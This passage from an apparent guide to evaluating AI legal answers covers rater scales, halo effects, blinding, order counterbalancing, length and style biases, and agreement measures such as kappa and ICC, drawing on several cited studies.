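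Whether judges score answers or rank them can affect which system they rate best. Nguyen and colleagues asked two graduate students with Vietnamese legal training to judge four systems' answers to 27 questions on labour law. The students scored each answer from 1 to 5 for completeness, factual grounding and legal correctness, and separately ranked the four answers to each question. On both scales 1 was best. All the systems used Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, and differed mainly in the languages they used. B1 worked entirely in Vietnamese. B2 translated an English question into Vietnamese before searching the statutes. B3 searched with the English question and gave the model the Vietnamese articles. B4 also searched with the English question, but translated the articles into English before giving them to the model.

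| System | Average rank | Legal correctness | Factual grounding | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B4 | 2.33 | 3.07 | 2.69 | 2.80 |
| B2 | 2.43 | 3.06 | 2.57 | 2.94 |
| B1 | 2.57 | 2.98 | 2.52 | 2.89 |
| B3 | 2.67 | 2.78 | 2.48 | 2.72 |

The order of the four systems by average rank is the exact reverse of their order by legal correctness, and also by factual grounding. B4 had the best average rank and B3 the worst, even though B3 had the best score on every criterion.

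Nguyen and colleagues did not measure which features of the answers led to this. The students may have valued something in the ranking that the three criteria left out, such as natural English, since B4's model had only English text to work from. Or some may have scored the criteria as if 5 were best, as it is on most scales, but ranked the answers correctly. That is a conjecture, but it would fit another of the study's results. When the scale was flipped so that high meant good, the students' grounding scores correlated negatively (ρ = −0.345) with an automatic measure of whether the cited passages supported the answer. The systems' averages for legal correctness also differ by at most 0.29 points, and with 27 questions chance could have reordered them.

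The precautions are easy. Organisers can make 5 the best score, print the descriptions next to the numbers, and include one obviously bad answer to catch anyone who reads the scale backwards. They can also ask the lawyers for an overall ranking on some of the questions, then ask about any contradictions between the rankings and the scores while the answers are still fresh in their minds.

### Useful to whom, and for what

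The lawyer wrote the reply about the charges for a frightened woman with no legal training, and it suits her. A lawyer preparing the boyfriend's defence would get almost nothing from it, because it cites no statute or case and doesn't discuss what happens if the main witness refuses to cooperate. A law student would need an explanation of why the State, not the victim, is the party to a criminal case. The same text could score 4, 2 and 3 for usefulness to these three readers, even if the raters agreed about its quality.

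Stanford Law School's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* gives the most detailed list of what makes an answer useful to members of the public. The school's Legal Design Lab started from 22 possible criteria and tested them in interviews and rating sessions with legal experts and members of the public. By these criteria, a good answer sets out steps the person can take, directs them to the right forms, and connects them with an organisation that can help, for instance through a phone number or an intake website. It is also specific to their state or county and asks for important facts they left out.

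The lab separates two groups of criteria, coverage and quality, that a single usefulness score combines. Coverage is whether the answer contains steps, contacts or citations, which a person or a program can check without knowing the law. Quality is whether they are right, including the deadlines, the order of events, the eligibility rules and the contact details. An answer with numbered steps and a filing deadline does well on coverage even if the deadline has already passed. If organisers ask raters only for a general impression of usefulness, they risk measuring mostly coverage, because that is what raters can see at a glance.

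Warnings are harder to score. Stanford Law School's criteria include a recommendation to consult a local lawyer and a notice that the answer may contain mistakes. Both protect the reader, but LLaMA-2-13B's reply about the accused friend was mostly a recommendation to see a lawyer, and it failed to help him because it contained so little else. A warning tied to the case is more useful. None of the three answers to the woman included a warning that a new statement contradicting her first one to the police could cause trouble for her, although LLaMA-2-13B's included advice to expect a request for a statement. A sensible instruction is to give credit for a warning when it names a particular risk or explains why this person needs a lawyer, and to ignore standard disclaimers.

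Current models do worst at referrals. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reported on an evaluation of 23 models by the testing company Vals AI and its partner NextLadder Ventures. The test is listed as the Access to Justice Benchmark on Vals AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max* page. The organisers developed 504 scenarios with legal-aid experts on civil problems in six American states, and used 252 of them for the published results. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the models could ask it questions and search the web. An automatic grader then scored each conversation against a rubric written by experts.

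The models met between 78% and 87% of the criteria when asked to explain legal concepts, but between 30% and 50% when asked to find a particular service, such as a local legal-aid group or a court's self-help centre. For 21 of the 23 models, at least 70% of the final responses mentioned a national directory of legal services. The experts at Vals AI consider this less useful than a local referral because the user still has to work out which of the listed organisations serves their area. Someone with an eviction hearing in a few days may not have time to do that.

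Qwen 3.8 Max, a model that Alibaba released in August 2026, came first, meeting 76.37% of the criteria overall. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Wonder Full followed with 74.94% and 74.68%, gaps that Vals AI treats as within the margin of error. No model reached the 80% that the organisers had set as the level for a dependable first contact. A model can evidently score in the seventies overall and still fail at least half of the criteria for referrals, so anyone who needs a system to refer people should check its referral score separately. EconoTimes also points out that the test measures whether responses met the experts' standards, not whether they helped real people find a lawyer or keep their homes.

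Even within one area of law, usefulness depends on who asks. Immigration Bench has seven types of user, including employers and university advisers. For the most vulnerable users, such as people with temporary protection from deportation, the best model met only 63.9% of the rubric items on average. A single usefulness score for all users can hide differences like this.

### Answers that are useful in form and wrong in law

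If an answer gets the law wrong, clear steps and a reassuring tone make it more dangerous than a vague answer, because they make it easy to act on. For example, a woman who is wrongly told that she can drop the charges against her boyfriend at any time, and exactly whom to call, may promise him that the case will go away.

Outdated law is a common source of such answers. In Immigration Bench, the models met 64.0% of the rubric items on established law but only 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. Web search helped, but the best model with search still met only 43.1% of the items on recent rules. An applicant can't tell from the answer that a rule has changed, and a lawyer who rates answers from memory may also miss a recent change.

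Members of the public are poorly placed to protect themselves from bad legal advice. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports experiments in which lay people read advice on traffic, planning and property law. When readers did not know whether a lawyer or a language model had written the advice, they were significantly more willing to act on the model's. A second experiment gave the same result. Readers who knew the source showed no significant difference in willingness. In a third experiment, lay people could tell the two kinds of advice apart without labels, so the preference was not simply due to a failure to notice a difference. The study discusses the length and complexity of the advice as possible factors.

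The models in those experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more persuasive or more often right. Either way, people's willingness to act on advice isn't evidence that it is correct. Lay people are the best judges of whether they understand an answer and know what to do next, while lawyers should judge whether doing it would be wise. Ideally, a study of advice for the public collects both kinds of rating and reports them separately.

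Averaging the criteria creates the same danger in another way. Karimi and colleagues tested systems on real questions from Persian-speaking clients. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria, using a lawyer's answer as a reference. They call practical usefulness "effectiveness" and use "objectiveness" to mean a professional and impartial tone. The systems used two small models, well behind the best of late 2026. They tested one of them, Gemma 3, both alone and with a search tool that follows links between related articles and rulings. The last column is the average of the other five.

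| System | Correctness | Effectiveness | Objectiveness | Clarity | Completeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.95 | 2.09 | 3.31 | 3.83 | 1.78 | 2.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B with search | 2.42 | 2.54 | 3.49 | 3.64 | 2.21 | 2.86 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.11 | 2.45 | 4.15 | 4.00 | 2.01 | 2.94 |

GPT-5-nano has the highest average because it scored better on tone and clarity, although Gemma 3 with search was more correct, more complete and more useful. Anyone who chose a system by the average would therefore get answers that are worse on those three measures.

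### When one impression raises all three scores

Human raters can mix up the criteria before anyone averages the scores. A confident opening or a neat layout may lead a lawyer to score an answer higher for accuracy, specificity and usefulness, and an early spelling mistake may lower all three scores. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after he found that when officers rated their men for separate qualities, such as intelligence and physique, the scores rose and fell together more than he thought believable. If the effect is strong, the three scores in a study mainly reflect each rater's general impression of the answer.

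In the study by Yao and colleagues, the average scores on all three criteria rose together from the plain model to LSIM. This could be a halo effect, or LSIM could really be better on all three. To tell which, one would need the scores of individual answers and a record of which lawyer gave them, not just the averages of three systems.

The first step is to correlate each lawyer's scores for one criterion with the same lawyer's scores for another. A high correlation may reflect a halo effect, in which a lawyer's overall impression of an answer influences both scores. But accuracy and usefulness should correlate to some extent anyway, because a wrong answer is seldom useful. Accuracy and specificity have less reason to. The next step is to compare scores across lawyers. In an invented example, lawyer A's accuracy scores correlate at 0.7 with A's specificity scores, at 0.5 with lawyer B's accuracy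 scores, and at 0.3 with B's specificity scores. The 0.3 is a rough guide to how far accurate answers also tend to be specific, since no single person's impression can have produced it. The rise to 0.7 when both scores come from A suggests a halo effect. So does the fact that A's accuracy scores correlate more strongly with A's specificity scores than with B's accuracy scores.

This check can't detect a halo effect that A and B share. If fluent prose impresses both equally, it raises the correlations across lawyers as well. The check also needs answers of varied quality, since correlations mean little when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5.

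Lawyers may share a halo effect, in which their overall impression of an answer influences its score on every criterion. Organisers can check for this by planting some answers that are specific but wrong, such as LLaMA-2-13B's answer about the dropped charges, and some that are general but true. Lawyers who keep the criteria separate will score the specific, wrong answers low for accuracy and high for specificity, and the general, true ones the other way round. If they don't, it may help to have them score all the answers for accuracy before specificity, or to assign each criterion to different lawyers. Both options take more time because someone has to read every answer again.

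Accuracy and usefulness are a special case, because here one score should sometimes limit the other. A lawyer may give a well-organised answer 4 for usefulness and 2 for accuracy, perhaps thinking that the steps would be helpful if the law were right. But nobody should send it to a client. A simple cap deals with this:

if accuracy ≤ 2, usefulness = the lower of the accuracy and usefulness scores

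Under this rule, the 4 becomes a 2. The threshold is consistent with the descriptions above, in which a score of 2 means the conclusion is wrong. An answer with the right conclusion can do as much harm if it contains a single wrong statement, such as a wrong filing deadline. The lawyers should therefore also have a box to tick for any error that could cause the user to lose a right, money or their liberty. A tick would limit usefulness to 2, whatever the accuracy score. Specificity needs no cap, because knowing that a wrong answer dealt with the right issue is useful to anyone who wants to improve the system.

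Organisers should keep the lawyers' original scores and apply the cap afterwards, when calculating the results. If the lawyers apply it themselves, the rule will make accuracy and usefulness scores rise and fall together, and nobody will be able to distinguish this from a halo effect.

The cap is less suitable for a lawyer who will check a draft line by line anyway, because a wrong conclusion wastes some of that lawyer's time but need not reach a client. It is also unsuitable for questions on which lawyers legitimately disagree, because a rater who favours the other side might mark a defensible conclusion wrong and so lower two scores at once. A second lawyer should confirm the error before the cap applies.

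## Showing answers without names and in random order

Lawyers who work from the same definitions and score descriptions may still rate an answer differently depending on who they think wrote it and what they read just before it. Organisers therefore hide from raters which system or person wrote each answer, which is called blinding, and vary the order in which the answers appear.

Blinding matters because people's opinions about AI may affect their ratings. A lawyer who worries about junior lawyers' jobs may look harder for mistakes in a model's answer, while an enthusiast may forgive them. In the first of their experiments with lay readers in *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) measured how naming the source of legal advice affects ratings. The 100 participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on advice by lawyers and by ChatGPT-4o, and the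 team told half of them who had written each piece.

| | ChatGPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 |
| Source named | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 |

Most of the model's lead disappeared when readers saw the labels, mainly because their ratings of the lawyers' advice rose by half a point. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that these readers felt they ought to trust a lawyer. The evidence for the effect is weak (p = 0.04, and weaker still in the team's Bayesian test), and practising lawyers may react differently. Still, if the team had shown every reader the labels, they would have reported a tie between the model and the lawyers.

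Hiding the names doesn't stop the order of the answers from affecting their ratings. The first answer a lawyer reads may set the standard for the rest, and by the fortieth question the lawyer may be tired and less strict. A mediocre answer also looks better after a terrible one than after an excellent one. If system A's answer always comes first, its average rating includes any effect of being first, and hiring more lawyers won't remove that effect.

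### Preparing the answers

The first step is to remove names and phrases that reveal whether a person or a model wrote the answer. In *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, a Stanford Law School podcast interview, Julian Nyarko says that in the study of contracts professors, his team deleted the opening of any model's answer that began by saying it was just a language model and the reader should hire a lawyer. The lawyers who wrote answers for Schneiders and colleagues often began by restating the case, so those researchers cut the restatements and had legal experts confirm that the meaning had not changed.

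The editor should delete only what identifies the author. In "I am only an AI, but you must reply before the hearing", the second half should stay because the user needs the warning. Phrases known for sounding like AI don't always show that an AI wrote the answer. Salinas and colleagues left in openings such as "This is a great question!" because many of the professors had also written them, and the raters were told this.

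Layout can also reveal which answers came from a model, because models often use headings, bold type and bullet points, and lawyers typing a quick reply rarely do. Salinas and colleagues instructed their models to avoid bullet points, then lightly standardised the typography and formatting of all the answers. When answers are meant for the public, this may make them less useful by removing features such as numbered steps. Lawyers could therefore score accuracy and specificity on a plain version, then usefulness on the original layout.

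A program then puts the answers in a separate random order for each question and each rater, and gives every answer a new code. The codes must not carry over from one question to the next. If one system is always "Answer B" and it invents cases, the lawyers will notice after enough questions and read its later answers with that in mind. Someone who does not rate the answers keeps the key that links codes to systems, and should open it only after all the scores are in and the team has decided which ratings, if any, to exclude.

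Once the scoring is over, the organisers ask the raters to guess who wrote each answer. Asking earlier would prompt them to look for clues. Schneiders and colleagues tested this kind of guessing in their third experiment, where 110 new participants rated each text from 1 (definitely a language model) to 6 (definitely a lawyer). Beforehand, the team removed openings such as "As a lawyer" from three of ChatGPT-4o's answers. The participants averaged 0.59 on a measure of how likely they were to rate a lawyer's text as more lawyerly than a model's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1, so they did only a little better than chance. Lawyers might do better because they know how their colleagues write.

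If raters are good at guessing who or what wrote each answer, the organisers can check whether an answer scored differently when its rater guessed correctly. They should interpret any difference cautiously, because the score may have influenced the guess. For example, a lawyer who finds an answer excellent may conclude that a colleague wrote it. Asking raters why they guessed as they did helps to separate guesses based on how an answer sounded from guesses based on how good it was.

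### Six orders for three systems

Random ordering puts each system first about equally often when there are hundreds of questions, but with only thirty, one system can easily come first too often by chance. It is then safer to use every possible order equally often, which researchers call counterbalancing.

Three systems, as in the study by Yao and colleagues, can be shown in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Across the six, each system appears twice in each position and twice directly after each of the others.

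Suppose A, B and C deserve average scores of 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2, but the lawyers add 0.3 to whichever answer they read first and take 0.3 from the last. If everyone reads them in the order ABC, the averages become 3.9, 3.8 and 2.9, and A wrongly comes out on top. With all six orders in equal use, each system's average changes by

(2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0 − 2 × 0.3) / 6 = 0

and B keeps its lead. The position effects need not add up to zero for this to work. If the lawyers only added 0.3 to the first answer and took nothing from the last, all three averages would rise by 0.1, and the differences between them would stay the same.

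Three lawyers who rate everything can share the orders out like this:

| Question | Lawyer 1 | Lawyer 2 | Lawyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC | BCA | CAB |
| 2 | ACB | CBA | BAC |
| 3 | BCA | CAB | ABC |
| 4 | CBA | BAC | ACB |
| 5 | CAB | ABC | BCA |
| 6 | BAC | ACB | CBA |

Each lawyer sees answers in all six orders, and on every question each system appears once in each position across the three lawyers. The pattern repeats every six questions, and questions are assigned to its rows at random so that nobody can learn the sequence. With 100 questions, four are left over after sixteen rounds, but this does little harm because positions still balance across the lawyers on each of those four.

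Answers from four systems can be shown in 24 orders, and answers from five in 120. With more than three or four systems, organisers usually use a smaller set of orders in which each system appears in each position equally often. This takes only as many orders as there are systems.

### Side by side or one at a time

A lawyer can see all the answers to a question on one page, or see them one at a time with other questions in between. The choice affects the scores and the cost.

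When answers are shown side by side, the lawyer works out the law once and applies it to all of them. Comparing the answers also helps the lawyer check them. If one answer tells the losing tenant about the ten-day limit for an appeal, the lawyer will notice that the other two leave it out. A lawyer who saw only those two, on different days, might have missed the omission both times. Comparison can also mislead, since a false deadline stated confidently in one answer may make a correct answer seem incomplete for not mentioning it.

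Showing answers side by side distorts their scores through contrast. Counterbalancing the order does not cancel this effect, because the best system always appears beside worse ones and the worst beside better ones. Suppose A, B and C deserve 4, 3 and 2, and contrast pushes each score away from the average of the other two by a fifth of the difference. A rises by 0.2 × (4 − 2.5) = 0.3 to 4.3, C falls by the same amount to 1.7, and B stays at 3. The ranking is still right, but the gap between A and C has grown from 2 to 2.6. Replacing C with a stronger system would also lower A's score, even if A's answers stayed the same. Scores from a side-by-side study are therefore weak evidence of whether a system is good enough to use, and they are not comparable with scores from a study of different systems.

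When a lawyer sees answers one at a time, each score depends less on the other answers, because the previous answer may come from any system and usually concerns another question. But the lawyer has to return to the same question several times, and may grade less strictly on Friday than on Monday. Random orders stop this drift from favouring one system, though the drift still adds noise.

Research outside law supports comparing texts with each other when the aim is to rank them. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) cites studies in which teachers assessed writing more consistently and accurately when they compared pieces two at a time.

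Yang and colleagues compared two ways of rating AI output with 51 practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 produced work for 30 tasks under prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate quality, so the team knew the intended order. Each lawyer got the tasks in a random order and alternated between choosing the better of two outputs and scoring single outputs against an expert's rubric. When the team pooled the judgments on each task, the order from the comparisons had an average Spearman correlation of 0.908 with the intended one, compared with 0.150 for the order from the rubric scores. The difference was much smaller for single judgments. Lawyers chose the output of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, and that output scored higher on the rubric in 54.2% of the corresponding pairs, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes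 for a rubric score.

This test changed two things at once. The lawyers who compared outputs went by their overall impression, while those who scored single outputs had to follow a rubric. Some of the gap may therefore come from the rubrics. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual rubric items were ties, which suggests that many items could not capture the differences the prompts had produced.

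Showing answers side by side is the better default for choosing among systems. Lawyers should see the answers one at a time if the aim is to find out whether they are fit to send. A study with both aims can show, say, a fifth of the answers in both formats, with different lawyers rating each format, and report how much the scores differ.

### Sixteen professors and 2,918 comparisons

The May 2026 working paper on contracts by Salinas and colleagues is a good example of blinding in legal evaluation. Sixteen professors each answered ten of the 40 questions, none of them their own, which produced 153 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered all 40. Both were leading models when the answers were rated in August 2025, but they are now well behind the best.

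The professors then rated the answers. A web page showed them a question and two anonymous answers, placed left and right at random, and they chose the one they would rather give to a student. They could not declare a tie. One answer in each pair came from a model and the other from a colleague or the other model, and no professor judged their own work. The pairs for each question came in a batch, so the professors did not have to keep switching topics. Most judged between 150 and 200 pairs.

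On average, the models won 75.33% of their comparisons with the professors (75.92% for Gemini and 74.75% for NotebookLM). Individual professors won between 2.96% and 51.15% of theirs, so the best professor was about level with the models. The models' advantage varied little with the type of question, and Gemini's win rate ranged from 74.24% on hypothetical cases to 77.17% on questions about a case or statute. All sixteen professors chose the models' answers more often than their colleagues' answers, with the lowest rate at 56%.

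Raters also flagged the models' answers for harm less often than the professors'. The team calculated the share of raters who flagged each answer at least once, and these shares averaged 3.53% for the models and 12.06% for the professors. The 95% confidence intervals (2.44–4.61% and 9.02–15.10%) do not overlap.

Blinding probably also mattered for the comparison between the two models. A rater who knew which answers came from NotebookLM might have expected them to be more reliable because it had access to the casebook. Without labels, the professors preferred NotebookLM's answers to Gemini's only about 40% of the time.

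Only the professors had to work within three minutes and without research, so the result is weak evidence of what they can write with more time. They marked only 14 of their 153 answers as being on something they did not teach or had to look up, and excluding these barely changed the results.

In trials, a choice took about 45 seconds, which is too short to check a citation. This is less worrying here than it would be for a memo on an obscure statute, because these professors teach the material every year and would recognise most errors on sight. But first impressions could still affect ratings made this quickly.

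### Did the professors reward polish?

Unlike a professor with a queue of students, a model writes complete, orderly sentences every time, so perhaps the raters preferred its better prose and paid less attention to the law. Irene Liu, who interviewed Nyarko for Stanford Law School, raised a similar objection when she asked him whether the AI had won because it sounded more confident.

Salinas and colleagues had tested for this. They measured seven features of each answer from its words and sentence structure alone, without regard to whether the law was right. These were length, readability, confidence of tone, structural organisation, legal references, nuance in the reasoning, and teaching support, which combined question marks with phrases that guide the student. They then estimated how the difference between two answers on each feature predicted the professors' choice. If P is the probability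 that the first answer wins and d₁ to d₇ are the differences, the model is in outline

log[P / (1 − P)] = b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + b₇d₇

The team standardised the features, so each coefficient b is the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference. The last column below converts b into the chance that an answer one standard deviation higher on that feature beats an answer that is equal in every other feature.

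| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length (logarithm) | 0.634 | 65% |
| Confident tone | 0.060 | 51% |
| Nuance | 0.018 | 50% |
| Structure | −0.006 | 50% |
| Legal references | −0.058 | 49% |
| Readability | −0.262 | 43% |
| Teaching support | −0.371 | 41% |

Only length, readability and teaching support had statistically significant effects. Longer answers did better, but answers that were easier to read or gave the student more guidance were more likely to lose. Confidence and tidy structure had no detectable effect, although the objection implies that they would be among the strongest influences.

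The team then used the seven features to predict how often the models would beat the professors. The models won more of the actual votes than predicted, and the gap was widest in the tenth of the pairs where the model's predicted chances were lowest. Salinas and colleagues conclude that style explains part of the preference and that content plausibly explains at least some of the rest. Nyarko told Liu that, in his reading, the models' answers were often more complete and dealt with exceptions, while the professors went straight to the point.

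The analysis rules out the simplest version of the objection, that these seven features account for the whole result, but it can't show that legal quality accounts for the rest. Nobody measured how smoothly the sentences ran, whether there were typing errors or how apt the examples were. These may also have influenced the vote, so style could matter more than the analysis suggests. It could also matter less, because the coefficient for length probably includes some credit for better law. An answer that states the rule and its exception is longer than one that states only the rule.

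Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes the models' answers as calibrated to the length and structure of human ones. The prompts asked for 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, with up to 155 if the question needed it. But these figures came from sample answers that professors had submitted with their questions, and the models' answers were compared with a different set, written later. Length remained the strongest predictor of the vote. An organiser who wants to remove the effect of length should match the lengths of the answers that raters will see for each question.

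Changing an answer's length and asking lawyers to compare again tests the effect of length more directly than a regression does. Yang and colleagues did this in 300 further comparisons, regenerating the lower-quality output to be longer than the better one. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better output was associated with length.

To illustrate such an estimate with made-up numbers, suppose lawyers choose the better output 70% of the time when it is longer and 44% when it is shorter. If length helps in the first case as much as it hurts in the second, its effect is half the difference, or 13 points. The 70% rate is 20 points above chance, so length accounts for 13/20, or 65%, of that advantage, and everything else accounts for the other 7 points. The calculation assumes that the rewritten output gained only words. If it also gained a useful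 exception or a second argument, some of the 13 points come from content. Yang and colleagues similarly caution that careful legal work may need more space.

Readers sometimes prefer the shorter text. In the study by Schneiders and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o's advice averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, yet lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT-4o's. Its advice was also harder to read, averaging 72 on a scale where 60 or above counts as very difficult, while the lawyers' averaged 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. The professors also preferred the less readable answers, although a sentence about contract law may be difficult because it is precise.

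Style can also undo the blinding if raters recognise the author by it. None of the professors told the team that they could identify the models' answers, but Nyarko concedes that one "can never totally exclude" it. Asking each of them after the last comparison to guess which answers came from the models would have given better evidence than their silence. Recognition alone would not explain the result, because the professors would also have had to favour AI, and Nyarko says many of them had not expected the models to come anywhere near their own level.

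A future study could separate the effect of writing style from that of legal content by editing the answers. A lawyer would rewrite some of the hurried human answers in fluent prose and some of the models' answers in rougher prose, without changing the legal content of either. Other lawyers would then compare the edited and original versions without knowing which is which. The original preference was largely about style if the edited human answers start to win, but not if the models' answers keep winning in rough prose. Planting a legal error in a few polished answers would show whether the raters still catch mistakes when the writing is good. The organisers should also record the word count of every answer. Length affects overlap metrics too, so a metric could appear to agree with the lawyers merely because both favour answers of a certain length.

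## Averaging several lawyers' scores and measuring their agreement

Three lawyers often give the same answer three different scores, even when the answers are shown without names and in random order. Most studies average the lawyers' scores and then compare the average with ROUGE or BERTScore.

Averaging helps because every score contains some error. One lawyer may be strict by habit, another may miss a sentence, and a third may be tired. If these errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error of an average of k scores is the typical error of one score divided by √k, so averaging four lawyers' scores halves it. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the lawyers make, such as failing to look up a precedent that the AI invented.

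An average also hides how far the lawyers were apart:

| | Lawyer 1 | Lawyer 2 | Lawyer 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Second answer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose these are accuracy scores on the scale suggested earlier. All three lawyers think the first answer's conclusion is broadly right but that it gets something important wrong, so an editor could correct it and use the rest. Lawyer 1 thinks the second answer's conclusion is wrong, while lawyer 3 thinks everything that matters in it is correct. Nobody should use that answer before finding out which of them is right. The Thai bar examiners split like this over the director who exceeded his authority, and their marks for the disputed answers average about 5 out of 10, a mark none of them gave.

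A plain average also gives every rater the same weight. In *Structured Evaluation of Legal Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Yu, Huang and Shao averaged the scores that a professor of family and inheritance law and a second-year law student gave to chatbots' answers to six Taiwanese exam questions. The student represented a typical learner, which is useful for judging whether an explanation is easy to follow. The professor's score probably deserves more weight on whether the answer applies the right statute.

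### Measuring agreement between two lawyers

In this invented example, lawyers A and B score ten answers for accuracy.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lawyer B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If two lawyers give the same score to six out of ten answers, their percentage agreement is 60%. This figure is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance, and it treats scores of 4 and 5 as just as much of a disagreement as scores of 1 and 5.

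Cohen's kappa removes the luck. If pₒ is the observed share of matching scores and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

To find pₑ, we assume each lawyer gives out the same mix of scores as before, but at random. A gave two 5s and B gave one, so both would give a particular answer a 5 with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Adding the corresponding products for the other four scores gives pₑ = 0.21, so κ = 0.39 / 0.79 = 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

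Weighted kappa also takes into account how far apart the scores are. It usually squares each difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. A and B differ by one point on four answers, so their average squared difference is 0.4. Random scoring would give 3.46, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/3.46 = 0.88.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but estimates chance agreement from all twenty scores pooled. Here alpha is 0.89. Its main advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing scores, for example when five lawyers each rate a different part of the set.

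The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC(2,1) = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(lawyers) + V(rest)]

V(lawyers) is the variance due to some lawyers being stricter than others, and V(rest) is the variance that neither the answers nor general strictness explains. For A and B, ICC(2,1) is 1.70 / (1.70 + 0.07 + 0.13) = 0.89. The 2 means the formula treats the lawyers as a sample of all the lawyers who might have rated the answers. The 1 means the figure applies to one lawyer's scores, while ICC(2,k) applies to the average of k lawyers' scores.

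| Measure | Question | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | How often do the lawyers give exactly the same score? | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | How much of the possible agreement beyond chance do they reach? | 0.49 |
| Weighted kappa | The same, if near misses count as partial agreement? | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How far is disagreement below chance, with any number of raters and missing scores? | 0.89 |
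| ICC(2,1) | How much of the variation in one lawyer's scores comes from the answers? | 0.89 |

The last three results are nearly identical because all three measures use squared differences. The choice between plain and weighted kappa affects the result far more. Plain kappa suits decisions such as pass or fail, where partial agreement is impossible. The ICC is the most convenient measure for scores that will be averaged, because it can be used directly to calculate how many lawyers are needed.

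A correlation between two raters can't replace these measures because it doesn't show whether the raters were equally strict. If B had scored every answer exactly one point below A, their correlation would be 1 even though they never gave any answer the same score. Yu, Huang and Shao report correlations of 0.71 to 0.85 between the professor and the student, which shows only that the two broadly agreed on which answers were better.

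### Why kappa can be low when nearly all answers are good

Suppose two lawyers rate the same 100 answers as good or bad and disagree about eight, with each lawyer calling four of the eight good. The table compares a set in which nearly all the answers are good with one in which about half are.

| | Both say good | They disagree | Both say bad | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all good | 90 | 8 | 2 | 92% | 0.29 |
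| Half good | 46 | 8 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 |

In the first set, each lawyer calls 94% of the answers good, so they would agree on about 89% of them by chance. Their agreement can therefore exceed chance by at most about 11 percentage points, and eight disagreements remove most of that margin. In the second set, chance agreement is only 50%.

The lower figure describes a real problem, although some researchers regard it as a defect of kappa. In the first set, the two lawyers called ten answers bad between them but agreed on only two of those, so a firm that wants to catch bad answers can't rely on either lawyer alone. The low kappa matters much less if the firm only wants to know the share of good answers, which both lawyers put at 94%. Organisers should publish percentage agreement and kappa together, along with how often each lawyer used each score. They can also add bad answers to the set.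 Enguehard and colleagues wrote 20 wrong or partly wrong answers for one of their tests because the model had produced so few.

### One exam, 230 marks

The most detailed evidence on how much legal graders differ comes from student exams. Hufeld, in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (2024), used an administrative law practice exam for third-semester students in Munich, about revoking a restaurant's licence. He chose 15 answers of varied quality. Each of 23 graders marked ten of them on the German scale from 0 to 18, so every answer had 15 or 16 graders. He gave the graders a suggested solution but deliberately no marking instructions.

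The gap between an answer's highest and lowest marks averaged 6.47 points, but it varied a lot. The marks ran from 2 to 5 for the least disputed answer and from 4 to 14 for the most disputed. Four answers had average marks below the pass mark of 4, but 27 of their 61 individual marks were passes.

Nagl and colleagues also cite Hufeld's figure that 42% of marks fell within one point of the answer's average. Hufeld calculated this from a normal curve with the average standard deviation of 1.85 points, not by counting marks. In his table of the actual marks, 109 of 230 (47%) are within one point. By either figure, most marks differ from the average by more than a point.

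Part of the disagreement arose because some graders were stricter than others. Two graders who marked the same ten answers gave them averages of 6.1 and 10.0. But correcting for strictness would leave much of the disagreement, because few graders consistently gave the lowest or the highest marks. One grader gave two answers the lowest mark they got from anyone, and gave another answer the highest mark it got.

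Hufeld also calculated the ICC for a single grader in three groups of five answers and got 0.62, 0.86 and 0.50. He takes this as a sign that some answers are more disputed than others. The first two groups suggest another explanation, which is that the ICC rises when the answers differ more in quality, even if the graders disagree just as much. The graders' marks for the same answer were about equally spread out in both groups, with average standard deviations of 1.76 and 1.80 points, but the answers' average marks ranged from 3.8 to 8.9 in the first group and from 3.0 to 14.1 in the second. The ICC may therefore be low in a test of several strong models whose answers are all fairly good, even if the lawyers graded carefully.

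These figures come from one beginners' exam and a mix of new and experienced graders, and Hufeld warns against applying them to the state examinations. Lawyers may well agree more when they rate short answers using a scale that clearly describes each score.

### From one lawyer to three

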